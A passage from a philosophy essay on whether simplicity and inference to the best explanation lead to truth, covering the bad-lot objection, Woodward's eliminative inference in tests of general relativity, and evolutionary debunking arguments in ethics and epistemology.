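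Weintraub finds a different contrast, which is that some familiar arguments against IBE have no counterpart for induction. For example, van Fraassen objects that the best explanation we have thought of may be "the best of a bad lot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains that choosing the best available explanation is a reliable rule only if the best explanation of all is usually among those we have considered. Weintraub thinks IBE may be more vulnerable than induction if its defenders can't answer such objections. But these objections concern how many hypotheses we have considered, and would apply even if we ranked the hypotheses by something other than simplicity.

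### Methods we can't do without

Some philosophers defend IBE on the grounds that we need it. Mackonis (2011) rejects four kinds of argument that IBE leads to truth, but thinks IBE is warranted pragmatically because it helps people cope with the world and they have no better method for going beyond their evidence. David Enoch and Joshua Schechter more ambitiously try to explain how we can be justified in believing what our most basic methods tell us.

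Enoch and Schechter begin with projects that we are rationally required to pursue, such as trying to understand the world around us. Suppose that we could succeed at such a project by using a certain method, and that if the method doesn't work, nothing we do will succeed. They think we are then justified in using the method without first having an argument that it is reliable. They think inference to the best explanation meets this condition, because if the best explanations were no guide to the truth, we would have no hope of understanding why things happen.

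Enoch and Schechter's approach is more promising than justifying a belief by the comfort it brings. A false belief can still comfort us, but the benefit they have in mind is understanding, which a method doesn't give us if it leads us to false explanations.

One objection is that needing a method to work is not a reason to believe that it does. A climber whose only way off a mountain is an old rope bridge has an excellent reason to cross it, but her predicament doesn't make the bridge any stronger. Similarly, our need for explanations may give us a reason to use IBE without giving us any reason to believe its conclusions. Enoch and Schechter could reply that, unlike the climber, we can't inspect our most basic methods without using them. That explains why nobody should demand an inspection, but van Fraassen could still say that we should use our best explanations without believing them.

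The proposal is also less helpful for simplicity than for IBE as a whole. To explain anything, we need *some* way of choosing between rival hypotheses, but it doesn't follow that we need any particular measure of simplicity. And in some ties we don't need to choose. A neuroscientist can study the brain her whole career without deciding between physicalism and a dualism on which experiences have no effects. But someone who refused to choose between green and grue would have no idea what colour to expect the next emerald to be, and if she treated every regularity this way, she would have no expectations about anything. Enoch and Schechter's argument is strongest for choices like this one, because no one could live without making them.

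### Lacking a check and having a reason for doubt

Alston held that it is reasonable to go on using an established, basic way of forming beliefs if we have no good alternative to it and no sufficient reason to think it unreliable. A sailor alone in fog with one compass is in a similar position. If she has no other way of finding north, she can't check the compass, but it doesn't follow that she should stop trusting it. She should stop if the needle points in a different direction each time she opens the case, because that is a reason to think it is faulty. The analogy isn't perfect, because she knows that most compasses work.

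A critic of simplicity can look for evidence that it misleads us, as well as objecting that nobody can check it. Similarly, some people who debunk moral beliefs offer evidence about where those beliefs came from, while others only demand independent evidence for them.

Bueno and Shalkowski (2020), in *Troubles with Theoretical Virtues*, say that nobody has given a reason to think that virtues lead to truth without assuming what is in dispute. They also describe cases in which virtues would have led us away from the truth. When Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun, Ptolemy's rival astronomy fitted the accepted physics, while Copernicus had no physics that could explain why a stone dropped on a moving Earth lands at our feet. He also still needed epicycles, circles whose centres move around larger circles. Bueno and Shalkowski conclude that anyone who had ranked the two theories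 by their virtues would have chosen Ptolemy's. They add that Newton's physics and Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive arithmetic from logic were outstandingly simple and unified, but Newton's theory is false and Frege's is inconsistent.

These cases are weak evidence that simplicity is unreliable. Bueno and Shalkowski themselves say that the available evidence also went against Copernicus. An astronomer who had ignored simplicity and followed the evidence would have made the same mistake, and nobody concludes from this that evidence is no guide to truth. The examples of Newton and Frege refute Whewell's view that a sufficiently unified theory is never false, but a feature can be a sign of truth without guaranteeing it, as dark clouds are a sign of rain. To show that simplicity is a bad sign, a critic would have to compare how often simple and complex theories turned out to be false. Citing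 famous failures is not enough, because Sober's warning about selective attention applies to them as much as to famous successes.

Bueno and Shalkowski also pose a dilemma for defenders of theoretical virtues. If a virtue is intrinsic to a theory, so that we can recognise it without looking at the world, then having it can't guarantee truth, because truth depends on the world. If we have to look at the world to see whether a theory has the virtue, then we can't use the virtue to choose between theories that are still tied after we have looked. A defender can accept that virtues are intrinsic but deny that he needs a guarantee, because he claims only that simple theories are more often true. They could be, even if simplicity is intrinsic.

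### Whether theories have virtues only if they are true

Bueno and Shalkowski's most distinctive charge is that we often can't say a theory has a virtue without assuming the theory is true. Their historical example is Mercury, whose orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers proposed that there was another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Its gravity would have accounted for the difference, as Neptune's had for the irregular orbit of Uranus. They searched for Vulcan repeatedly and eventually concluded that it didn't exist. So, according to Bueno and Shalkowski, Newton's theory never had the power to explain these details of Mercury's orbit. Anyone who had cited that power as a reason to believe the theory would have been assuming the theory was correct.

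This would make the argument for Newton's theory premise-circular, which is worse than being rule-circular. But astronomers didn't have to assume that Vulcan existed to judge how well it would explain Mercury's orbit. They could calculate what a planet of a given mass and position would do, and the calculation remained correct after the search failed. Lipton's definition of loveliness is conditional in the same way. Bueno and Shalkowski object that moving from "it would explain this well if it were true" to "it is true" just expresses hope. That may be so, but it is a different objection, because someone who makes this move isn't assuming his conclusion, even though he might be relying on a bad sign of truth.

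The charge is even weaker against simplicity. Astronomers could tell that the Vulcan hypothesis added one planet to the solar system without knowing whether that planet existed.

Bueno and Shalkowski think that philosophers are in a worse position than astronomers. David Lewis believed that there are countless other worlds as real as ours, and that they explain facts about what is possible, such as that he could have been a dentist. If those worlds don't exist, they don't explain anything. Lewis could answer, as the astronomers could, that his theory would explain these facts well if it were true. But astronomers could look for Vulcan with a telescope, while nobody can look for Lewis's worlds, so he has to rely entirely on the judgement that his theory would be a good explanation.

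## What remains of the inference if simplicity is set aside

Astronomers gave up on Vulcan because they searched for it and didn't find it. They never had to decide how much an extra planet counted against a theory. Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, argues that scientists can often choose between explanations this way, by gathering more evidence. Premise 1 of the argument against relying on simplicity is that anyone who uses IBE must rank equally supported explanations by simplicity or a similar virtue. If Woodward is right, this premise matters less than it seemed to, because scientists can often break the tie with new evidence instead.

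### Inference to the only explanation

Woodward calls his alternative *inference to the only explanation* and takes its structure from the philosopher Alexander Bird:

1. Some fact has an explanation.
2. Only certain hypotheses could explain it.
3. Evidence, often combined with accepted theory, rules out all of them but one.
4. So we should accept the one that is left.

Woodward thinks that many famous examples of IBE were actually arguments by elimination. When J. J. Thomson concluded that cathode rays consist of negatively charged particles, he wrote that he could "see no escape from the conclusion", which suggests he thought nothing else fitted his experiments. Charles Darwin wrote that a false theory would hardly explain so many facts so well, which sounds like IBE, but he also argued that traits with no function refute divine creation. Such traits don't strictly refute it, since a creator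 might have had reasons for giving animals useless organs. Woodward can allow for this because he also counts a rival as eliminated if the evidence makes it highly improbable. But how improbable it becomes depends partly on its prior, so his method doesn't avoid priors entirely.

Woodward denies that a hypothesis deserves any extra belief because it would explain the evidence well if it were true. In a 2024 draft of the paper, he compared explanation with prediction. It would be very useful to predict diabetes or schizophrenia from just a few genes, but this is no reason to think we can, and in fact a great many genes each make a tiny difference. Similarly, suppose we notice that people's headaches go away when they take aspirin. The hypothesis that aspirin relieves headaches through a particular mechanism would explain more than the bare hypothesis that it relieves them. But we have no evidence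 yet for that mechanism rather than another, and the detailed hypothesis includes the bare one, so it can't be more probable.

Woodward makes the same point about simplicity with two correlated variables. Suppose, for example, that people who drink more coffee have more heart attacks. Perhaps coffee causes the heart attacks, or perhaps smokers drink more coffee and smoking causes them. The first hypothesis is simpler because it has one causal connection and no third factor, but a competent epidemiologist would not believe it for that reason. She would check whether the correlation disappears among people who have never smoked, or run a randomised experiment. Woodward adds that if nobody could get such evidence, we would not be entitled to believe either hypothesis, so in those cases he accepts the conclusion of the argument against relying on simplicity.

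### How physicists eliminated the rivals to general relativity

Woodward's best example of elimination is the testing of Einstein's general relativity, the theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Physicists worked out a general description of theories of gravity, the parameterised post-Newtonian formalism, and looked for experiments that would exclude whole groups of them, rather than waiting for rivals to be proposed one at a time.

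The argument begins with the equivalence principle, part of which is that objects made of different materials fall with the same acceleration. Very precise experiments have found no difference, which rules out every theory that predicts one large enough for them to detect, including theories nobody has written down.

The theories that remain mostly treat gravity as curvature, as Einstein did, but disagree about the details. In weak gravity, like that of the solar system, the formalism describes their differences with ten numbers. One of these, γ, measures how much a given mass curves space. Light that just grazes the Sun should bend by

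$$\frac{1+\gamma}{2} \times 1.75 \text{ arcseconds}.$$

In general relativity γ is exactly 1. If mass didn't curve space at all, γ would be 0 and light would bend half as much. In 2002 physicists measured the delay of radio signals passing near the Sun on their way to and from the Cassini spacecraft. Their results, published in 2003, put γ within a few parts in 100,000 of 1. Once we know γ, we can calculate a second number, β, from the shift in Mercury's orbit that led astronomers to posit Vulcan, and β is also very close to 1.

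None of these steps depends on a preference for simplicity. They would rule out a simple theory with γ equal to 0 and keep a complicated one with the right values.

However, one well-known family of rivals is harder to get rid of. In 1961 Carl Brans and Robert Dicke proposed a theory with an extra field and an adjustable parameter ω. In their theory β is 1, as in Einstein's, and

$$\gamma = \frac{1+\omega}{2+\omega}.$$

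If ω is 5, γ is about 0.86 and light bends 7 per cent less than Einstein predicted, which physicists would have noticed long ago. But a large enough ω brings γ as close to 1 as we like. The Cassini result eliminates only the versions in which ω is below about 40,000. A better experiment would raise that limit, but versions with a larger ω would remain.

The likelihood argument helps a little here. Someone who thought before the experiments that ω might well be small had to give some probability to values that turned out to be wrong, so the results favour general relativity over her theory. But if she had fixed ω at a billion from the start, both theories would make the results we have equally probable, and the experiments would give us no reason to prefer general relativity.

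Physicists don't try to exclude some other rivals. For example, the equivalence principle might fail for a material nobody has tested, or might fail everywhere next year, and no experiment has excluded either hypothesis. Physicists may have good reasons for ignoring such hypotheses, such as the background facts that Norton emphasises, but they apply those reasons before they start eliminating theories. So although they didn't use simplicity to choose among the theories they tested, they may have used something like it to decide which theories were worth testing.

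Woodward's answer to the versions with an enormous ω is to treat theories as claims about what depends on what within a certain range of conditions, and to count two theories as competitors only if they disagree substantially about this within that range. On this view, a physicist doesn't have to exclude a theory that differs too little from Einstein's to matter in the solar system. But her conclusion is then weaker. She can accept that light bends around the Sun very nearly as Einstein predicted, but not that the extra field doesn't exist.

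### The best of a bad lot

The second step of Woodward's inference is that the true explanation is on the list. Van Fraassen's bad-lot objection is that we may have no reason to believe this.

In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén adapts one of van Fraassen's examples to show the problem. You hear scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and your cheese disappears. You consider three explanations: someone is playing an elaborate prank, you are both hallucinating and losing your memory, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, so if you haven't thought of a mouse, inferring the best explanation will lead you to believe something very improbable.

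This would be a problem even if simplicity were an excellent sign of truth. The probability that the top-ranked candidate is true is

$$P(\text{the truth is on the list}) \times P(\text{it comes top} \mid \text{it is on the list}).$$

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that our list of candidate explanations includes the truth, and that when it does, we rank the truth first half the time. Our choice then has a 20 per cent chance of being true. Even perfect ranking would raise this only to 40 per cent. A proof that simplicity is truth-conducive could improve our ranking, but it would not make the list more likely to include the truth. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) say in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that IBE therefore can't be rationally compelling unless we assume *privilege*, meaning that for some reason we are disposed to think of the right hypotheses.

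Lipton's requirement that the best explanation also be good enough would probably save us from the prank, but it doesn't help when a false explanation also seems good enough. In the 1920s most geologists believed the continents had always been roughly where they are now. Dellsén thinks the evidence at the time arguably supported them against Alfred Wegener, who said the continents had moved.

Lipton tried to show that the objection undermines itself. Van Fraassen grants that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have. But scientists rank theories using background theories, and if these were badly wrong, the rankings would be too. So the background theories must be largely true. Scientists arrived at them in the same way, by thinking of candidates and ranking them. Therefore scientists must be fairly good at thinking of true theories, which is what van Fraassen doubted.

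Dellsén replies that "good at ranking" has two meanings. It may mean that scientists usually give the higher rank to the theory their evidence supports more. Van Fraassen can grant this, but it doesn't follow that their background theories are true, because evidence can be misleading. The geologists who rejected Wegener, for example, may have ranked the theories correctly by the evidence they had. "Good at ranking" may instead mean that scientists usually give the higher rank to the theory that is closer to the truth. Then their background theories probably do have to be largely true, but van Fraassen never granted that scientists are good at ranking in this sense. He also needn't accept that scientists arrived at their background theories by IBE.

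I think Dellsén is right. Even if Lipton had shown that scientists usually think of true theories, the result would hold only on average across all their work, and would give us little reason to expect the truth among the first few ideas about a subject nobody understands yet.

Lipton also suggested comparing a hypothesis with its negation, since one of the two must be true. But "nobody is playing a prank" doesn't explain the scratching or the missing cheese. If we chose whichever explained them better, we would infer that someone is playing a prank, and by the same reasoning that the cheese is alive.

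In some areas, Woodward can answer the problem of a bad lot better than Lipton can. The formalism for theories of gravity covers countless theories nobody has thought of, so experiments can exclude unconceived rivals along with familiar ones. He also points out that the standard model of particle physics correctly predicts the electron's magnetic moment to about one part in a trillion, and that any serious rival would have to match this, which makes it hard to invent one that differs from the standard model in an interesting way. A rival that copies all the standard model's past predictions and changes the next one is easy to invent, but it raises the problem of ties again rather than the problem of a bad lot.

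### Fischer's two questions

The philosopher Bob Fischer separates these problems clearly. Suppose we want to believe the truth, and have found a fact and several potential explanations of it. Fischer (2014), in *Why it doesn’t matter whether the virtues are truth-conducive*, asks two questions:

- Is one of these hypotheses likely to be true?
- If so, which one?

According to IBE, one of the candidate explanations is probably true if at least one would explain the fact satisfactorily, and the one most likely to be true is the one that does best on virtues such as simplicity, generality and predictive power. Van Fraassen's bad-lot objection is to the first claim. Fischer responds to critics who object to the second, and who think IBE wouldn't help us find the truth even if we *knew* it was on the list. He argues that their objection assumes a model of IBE that we have no reason to accept.

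Fischer's title suggests that IBE could survive even if the virtues weren't signs of truth. His later work explains how a virtue could still be useful in that case. In a review of Fischer's 2017 book *Modal Justification via Theories*, Biggs quotes him as granting that we shouldn't believe a hypothesis because it is the simplest. But Fischer also thinks that, other things being equal, "we have every reason to prefer the simplest", because this helps us reach the truth in the long run. People who choose the more complex of two otherwise equal theories are often trying to save a favored theory from contrary evidence, as with Uri Geller's excuse that he was having an off night. A policy of choosing simple theories protects us from this habit. Fischer concludes that simplicity can justify *accepting* a hypothesis, in the sense of using it as a premise in our reasoning, without justifying believing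 it.

Biggs doubts that acceptance and belief can be separated so easily. If choosing the more complex theory usually leads us into error, then simpler theories are more often true, and we should be more confident in them. This seems right for theories that people propose to rescue their opinions. But then our reason for confidence is a fact about the people who propose complex theories, and we could check it by looking at how those theories turned out. That fact gives us no reason to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses if nobody had a motive for adding the complications.

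Biggs also argues that if using a premise keeps leading us to true conclusions, the best explanation is that the premise is true, so we can come to believe it after all. This repeats the no-miracles argument and is circular in the same way. It also fails if a rival premise would have led us to the same conclusions.

### Four policies for a tie

Physicists have had a tie of this kind since the early twentieth century. They once thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether, as sound travels through air. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it and failed. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether but supposed that objects shrink as they move through it. In the finished version of his theory, clocks also slow down, and the two effects exactly hide the motion. In 1905 Einstein dropped the ether. He held that no object is absolutely at rest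 and that the shrinking and slowing are due to the nature of space and time. If we leave gravity aside, the two theories have the same equations, and any observation is as probable on one as on the other. Lorentz's theory is like the coin with two hidden biases that exactly cancel, while Einstein's is simpler because it has no ether and no hidden state of rest.

A physicist who knows all this could adopt any of four policies. The most cautious is to *suspend judgement*, believing neither theory. She then can't be wrong about the ether, but she will never have an answer, because no experiment could give her one. If she suspends judgement about everything in the two theories, she loses much more, because she also withholds belief from claims that the evidence supports very well. For example, both theories predict that the clocks on navigation satellites lose about seven microseconds a day because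 of their speed. Engineers have to correct for this, since light travels about two kilometres in that time.

She could instead *accept only what the rivals share*. This gives her the equations and the slow clocks. Woodward would probably be satisfied, since he thinks that what matters in an explanation is what depends on what. But she can't say whether the clocks are slow because of the ether or because of the nature of time. The policy works well here only because these two theories have so much in common. The green and grue hypotheses agree on nothing about emeralds first observed after *t*, and the hypotheses of an ordinary world and of Descartes's demon agree only about our experiences. If she counts every rival anyone could invent, all they are sure to share is the evidence she already has, so she still needs a reason to leave most of them out.

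A third policy is to *accept the simplest theory as a working hypothesis* without believing it. She thinks in Einstein's terms, uses them to look for new theories, and admits that she doesn't know whether there is an ether. Van Fraassen could approve, since he thinks simplicity is a reason to use a theory. Fischer's reason also has some force here, because Lorentz was trying to save the ether from an experiment that had failed to detect it. The policy lets her switch theories later without having been wrong. In the 1980s the physicist John Bell suggested that going back to Lorentz's view might be the easiest way to make sense of quantum experiments in which distant particles seem to affect each other instantly. But she has to give up the claim to know what the world is like, and she may find it hard to remember this after forty years of reasoning as if there were no ether.

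Finally, she could *believe the simplest*. Of the four policies, only this one leads her to conclude that there is no ether. But she needs a reason to think Einstein's theory is more probable, and that reason has to come from her priors, since the evidence is the same for both theories. If she is wrong, no observation will show it, and she may be slower to take a suggestion like Bell's seriously.

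In the case of Einstein and Lorentz, I think the second and third policies together give physicists nearly everything they need. They can make every prediction and look for new theories without taking a view on whether the ether exists. So premise 1 is false if it means that we must use simplicity to decide *what to believe* whenever two explanations are tied, because we can decline to choose, or choose only which one to work with.

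This is much harder to do with green and grue, where declining to choose would leave us with no expectations. A jeweller could adopt "all emeralds are green" as a working hypothesis, but if she orders stock based on it, insures the stones and would be astonished to see a blue one, it is hard to see what more believing it would involve.

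## Whether debunking arguments undermine themselves

A *debunking argument* is an argument that a belief loses its justification because its causes have no suitable connection with its truth. For example, we can hardly help expecting the next emerald to be green, but this expectation may reflect human psychology more than facts about emeralds. If evolution or upbringing would have given us a preference for simple hypotheses whether or not they tend to be true, we would have a reason to distrust that preference, which is worse than being unable to check it.

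Philosophers have mostly used debunking arguments against moral beliefs. Critics reply that these arguments also discredit the standards debunkers rely on, including those for judging one explanation better than another.

### The evolutionary argument against moral realism

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce argued in 2006 that evolution challenges this view. People who looked after their children left more descendants than people who didn't, so we should expect to believe that parents ought to look after their children, whether or not it is true. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* quotes Darwin's speculation that if we had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

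Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, sets out the argument in four premises, which are roughly as follows:

- Empirical premise: We have good reason to think that natural selection favoured our moral instincts mainly for something other than producing true moral beliefs.
- Etiological principle: If so, and if moral realism is true, the balance of independent evidence suggests that our moral beliefs are unreliable, unless we can confirm them with some other faculty whose origins don't raise the same doubts.
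- Autonomy clause: We have no such faculty.
- Epistemic principle: If the balance of independent evidence suggests that our moral beliefs are unreliable, they lose their justification.

It follows that if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs aren't justified. Debunkers usually hope their readers will find this conclusion unacceptable and give up realism.

The reasoning is easier to judge when we have nothing at stake. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, imagines aliens who resemble us except that they never enter certain huge forests. When visitors from Earth ask why, the aliens answer that the forests are forbidden, and seem puzzled that anyone can't tell. The visitors find only lead underground, and work out that it was once radioactive thorium, whose radiation would have caused mutations in the aliens' offspring. They conclude that natural selection favoured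 aliens with an inborn aversion to the forests. Koon thinks the aliens lose their justification for believing that the forests are forbidden once they learn this. We have no similar reason to distrust our eyes, because animals that see predators and cliffs accurately tend to live longer.

A debunker doesn't need to know the truth about the forests or about morality. *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* (Shafer-Landau 2012) gives the example of a man who announces that there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the oceans. We have no idea how many there are, but if we learn that he took the figure from the American trade deficit, we know enough to disregard his claim.

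The word "independent" in Koon's premises rules out an obvious reply that uses a moral belief to defend moral beliefs. A realist might say that evolution led us to the truth because it led us to believe that pain is bad, and pain *is* bad. Koon compares him to an astrologer who, told that the stars can't affect our lives, answers that she has seen in the stars that her horoscopes are reliable. The *independence requirement* is that when we have evidence against one of our ways of forming beliefs, we must judge its reliability without relying on it. For example, a woman who learns that a drug has impaired her mathematical reasoning can still use what she knows about pharmacology, but not her impression that her proofs are correct.

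This differs from the demand that we justify everything independently. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, illustrates the difference with two people who might make you doubt that the wall in front of you is green. A sceptic who has done no tests tells you that all your senses might be deceiving you, while an optometrist has tested your eyes and found signs of colour blindness. You may be entitled to dismiss the sceptic, but you can't answer the optometrist by insisting that the wall is green. Vavova thinks debunkers have to resemble the optometrist. If they only demand proof that our moral beliefs are true, their argument has nothing to do with evolution and works just as well against everything else we believe.

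### Harman's test

Gilbert Harman gave an older argument that sounds similar. In *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of his 1977 book, he asks us to imagine turning a corner and seeing some children pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire. We see at once that this is wrong. To explain why we think so, we have to mention the children, the cat and our own moral sensibility, but we don't have to assume that the act really is wrong.

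A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of this thought includes a real proton that made the trail, so the thought is evidence for the proton. It would not be evidence if his training and expectations explained it equally well without one. Belief in numbers is also supported, though indirectly, because physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe.

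Some realists, most famously Nicholas Sturgeon, reply that moral facts do explain things. We might say, for example, that Hitler did what he did because he was depraved. Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, objects that nobody has shown that moral facts belong in the best explanation of the world. Harman considers whether the children might burn the cat *because* it is wrong, and answers that their belief that it is wrong would explain their behaviour just as well.

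If Harman is right, we have no observational evidence for moral facts. He says this is a reason to take seriously the view that there are none, but he doesn't say that the view follows automatically. To conclude that there are no moral facts, we need the further principle that we shouldn't believe in things that explain nothing. That is an appeal to parsimony, and Huemer doubts that philosophers can justify such appeals in the way scientists do.

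An evolutionary debunker doesn't need parsimony at this point, because she can allow that there may be moral facts and argue only that we would have no way of knowing them. So the two arguments have different weaknesses. If parsimony is no sign of truth, nobody can use Harman's test to reject moral facts, but the evolutionary argument could still succeed. If biologists found that our moral instincts weren't products of natural selection, the evolutionary argument would lose its empirical premise, but Harman's argument would be unaffected.

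### Companions in guilt

In 1988 Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argued that Harman's test threatens more than morality. Suppose the physicist judges that a proton explains the trail better than a fault in the apparatus that would leave exactly the same trail. We can explain his judgment by his education and perhaps a natural liking for simple stories, without assuming that the proton really *is* the better explanation. So if failing the test is a reason to give up facts about right and wrong, it is also a reason to give up facts about which explanations are best. But Harman needs those facts to apply his test, because the test depends on what belongs in the *best* explanation.

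Hilary Putnam similarly thought that scientists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence to decide what to believe, so anyone who dismisses all values as subjective must also dismiss much of science. In 2007 Terence Cuneo used the comparison between moral and epistemic facts to argue for moral realism. He reasoned that if there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what we have reason to believe, which are called epistemic facts. Since he held that there are epistemic facts, he concluded that there are moral facts too. Philosophers call these *companions-in-guilt* arguments because the moral realist answers an accusation against moral facts by arguing that something respectable is equally guilty.

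Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, makes the problem precise by stating the principle that Harman seems to rely on. It says that a person is justified in believing only facts about which judgements she makes and whatever belongs to the best explanation of her making them. Pust argues that this principle defeats itself. A psychologist could presumably explain why Harman accepts it by describing his training and the examples that impressed him, without assuming that the principle is true. The principle therefore implies that Harman isn't justified in believing it.

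Harman can avoid this problem, because he himself calls such a principle "too strong". Facts about the average American never explain what we observe about any particular American, but we can still get evidence for them by studying particular Americans. Perhaps facts about good explanations are like this. We don't have to believe in mysterious facts about merit in baseball if the best team is just the one that wins most often. Similarly, "simpler hypotheses are better" might mean only that simpler hypotheses are more often true. If this claim about frequencies were true, it could help explain why people who prefer simple hypotheses make successful predictions, so it could pass Harman's test.

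Sayre-McCord could reply that this leaves out the claim that we *ought* to believe what is more often true. He would be right, and a moral realist may cite that claim as another "ought" comparable to the moral one. But whether simplicity is a sign of truth is a question about how often simpler theories are true. The comparison with morality therefore supports only the weaker reading of premise 2 of the argument against relying on simplicity, and that reading leaves the question open.

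Even for morality, people can respond to the comparison by rejecting both moral and epistemic realism. Koon agrees that the two are closely linked, but thinks this mostly casts doubt on epistemic realism too.

### The self-undermining objection

Evolutionary debunkers face their own version of the problem, because Koon's etiological and epistemic principles are claims about what we have reason to believe, and natural selection may have shaped our opinions about that too. Vavova discusses the belief that, since every tiger we have met was a carnivore, we have reason to expect that the next one will be. Evolution would make us expect this because people who expected otherwise would have been eaten. But the expectation would have protected people whether or not the past tigers really were a *reason* for it.

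A debunker who attacks realism about morality seems to have an equally good argument against realism about reasons for belief. Vavova thinks this second argument can't succeed. It is meant to give us a reason to distrust our beliefs about reasons, but if we distrust them, we can't rely on that reason. If the debunker lets us keep some of these beliefs so that we can follow her argument, we can also keep the belief that tigers having been carnivorous in the past is a reason to expect future tigers to be carnivorous.

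Selim Berker has made a similar objection, as have Arnon and Yair Levy. Koon reconstructs it in six steps, in which "moral beliefs" and "epistemic beliefs" mean these beliefs as realists understand them:

1. Suppose that evolutionary debunking removes the justification for our moral beliefs.
2. If it does, it also removes the justification for our epistemic beliefs.
3. If it removes the justification for our epistemic beliefs, we shouldn't accept the epistemic principles that debunkers use.
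4. If we shouldn't accept those principles, debunking doesn't remove the justification for our moral beliefs.
5. So debunking doesn't remove the justification for our moral beliefs.
6. This contradicts step 1, so the supposition is false.

The blog post *Self-Undermining Skepticisms* (2015) gets a similar result without relying on the evolution of epistemic beliefs. It reconstructs Street's argument as depending on the principle that we should give up a belief if its causes are insensitive to its truth and we have no independent grounds for thinking it reliable. This principle is an abstract philosophical claim, so its truth makes no causal difference to what anyone thinks. If we also have no independent grounds for trusting our belief in it, then by its own standard we should give it up.

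A reader of the post objected that we can't do without this kind of debunking. He had once met a man who said he had seen in a vision that the world was about to end, and the reader suggested that it would surely matter if the man had been taking meth. The author replied that, whatever the man had taken, we should reject the prophecy because it is already extremely improbable and a vision is poor evidence for it. But this reply depends entirely on the prior probability, and the reader pointed out that he had no non-circular justification for his confidence that tomorrow will resemble today.

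### Koon's replies

Koon thinks nobody has yet established step 2. Researchers largely agree that moral instincts evolved to help people cooperate, but they know almost nothing about how epistemic norms evolved. Koon doesn't want to rely on this ignorance, though. Our epistemic instincts may have evolved because they helped our ancestors form true beliefs about their surroundings, or because they helped members of a tribe agree with one another. Either way, natural selection would not have favoured true beliefs *about epistemology*. A disposition to trust what other people tell us might have helped our ancestors find water, for example, without anyone having a true belief about whether such trust is reasonable.

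McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, gives a more optimistic reason to think that debunking won't spread. He points out that primates who reason badly about numbers, logic or causes will die sooner, so natural selection favours true beliefs about these things. But he claims this only for non-normative beliefs, and a belief about what we have reason to believe is normative. Someone who agrees with Psillos that reliable rules justify beliefs could try to extend the defence. If justification is just reliability, whatever made our rules reliable also made them good epistemic rules. But a strict debunker will say that the independence requirement forbids assuming this theory of justification.

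Koon's more serious reply is that the self-undermining objection would prove too much. Suppose Eric has just formed opinions about several moral questions he had never thought about before. He then learns that he has taken Stopsucarin, a drug that distorts all his judgements about what he ought to do and what he has reason to believe, without making him feel any different. Eric decides that he should give up his new moral opinions, which seems very sensible.

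But if the objection to debunking works, it also applies to Eric. The drug affects his epistemic judgements too, so he shouldn't accept the principle that led him to doubt his moral opinions. Without that principle, he has lost his reason to give them up. The objection therefore implies that he can keep his moral opinions unchanged despite evidence that all his normative judgements are unreliable, and nobody should accept that.

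Koon thinks the mistake is in step 4. Losing confidence in the principle doesn't make Eric's moral opinions trustworthy again. He has doubts about his moral opinions *and* about how to respond to those doubts, so he should suspend judgement about both. Koon suggests that the evidence may undermine Eric's opinions by itself, even if Eric can't rely on an argument that it does.

The objection might instead be that debunkers are inconsistent, because they use an epistemic principle while holding that evolution has debunked such principles. Koon answers that most debunkers aren't realists about epistemic facts. Street, for example, is a constructivist, who thinks that facts about reasons depend on our own attitudes, so she has no difficulty explaining how we could know them. An error theorist, who thinks that all claims about what we ought to do or believe are false, can use the principle without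 believing it, because she only wants to show that our moral and epistemic standards conflict. So, in Koon's view, only debunkers who are epistemic realists are inconsistent.

### How far these replies reach

Eric's case is a good answer to anyone who thinks that self-undermining restores our moral beliefs, but it is less clear that it helps a debunker who wants to assert her conclusion. We haven't taken the drug, so we can judge that Eric ought to suspend judgement. But if evolution has distorted everyone's judgements about reasons, nobody can make the same judgement about us. Koon accepts a similar point about Eric himself, who ought to suspend judgement but can't rationally be confident that he ought to. A debunker whose argument applies to her own epistemic beliefs is in the same situation, so she may be right but can't claim to have shown it.

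Evolution also differs from the bottle of pills in how we learn about it. To make the case work, Koon stipulates that Stopsucarin doesn't interfere with Eric's ability to learn about the drug, so he can read the label and trust it. We believe in evolution because it explains fossils, anatomy and the distribution of species far better than any rival does. If we lost our justification for ranking explanations, we would also lose our justification for believing in evolution, and therefore the debunker's empirical premise.

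A debunker might answer that she is attacking only our beliefs about good reasoning, not the reasoning itself. Many people ride bicycles without knowing what keeps a bicycle upright, and a biologist can presumably draw good inferences without a justified theory of inference. This reply is reasonable and protects the empirical premise, but it protects simplicity in the same way. Even if nobody is justified in believing that simplicity is a sign of truth, we might still draw good inferences by choosing simple hypotheses.

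The constructivist's answer doesn't carry over to simplicity as easily. If our attitudes determine the moral facts, it is easy to explain how we know them. Perhaps our attitudes also determine what counts as reasonable, so that it is reasonable for us to expect green emeralds and for a speaker of the "grue" language to expect blue ones. But the colour of the emeralds doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Constructivists can explain how we know that we have a standard of simplicity, but they still have to explain why the world would conform to it.

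### Debunking the preference for simplicity

A defender of simplicity might object to a debunking argument that we can't show that our preference for simple hypotheses misleads us unless we already know how simple the world is. Vavova defends moral realism in this way, arguing that we can't tell whether we are likely to be mistaken about morality if we aren't allowed to assume anything about what morality is like.

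Koon answers with the case of Marcus, who has various beliefs about morphic resonance fields. Marcus then learns that all of these beliefs come from a microchip that neuroscientists put in his brain to swindle him. He should stop trusting them, even though he now has no idea what the fields are like or whether they exist. Similarly, a critic of our preference for simplicity wouldn't need to know how simple the world is if he could show that the preference comes from a source with no connection to truth.

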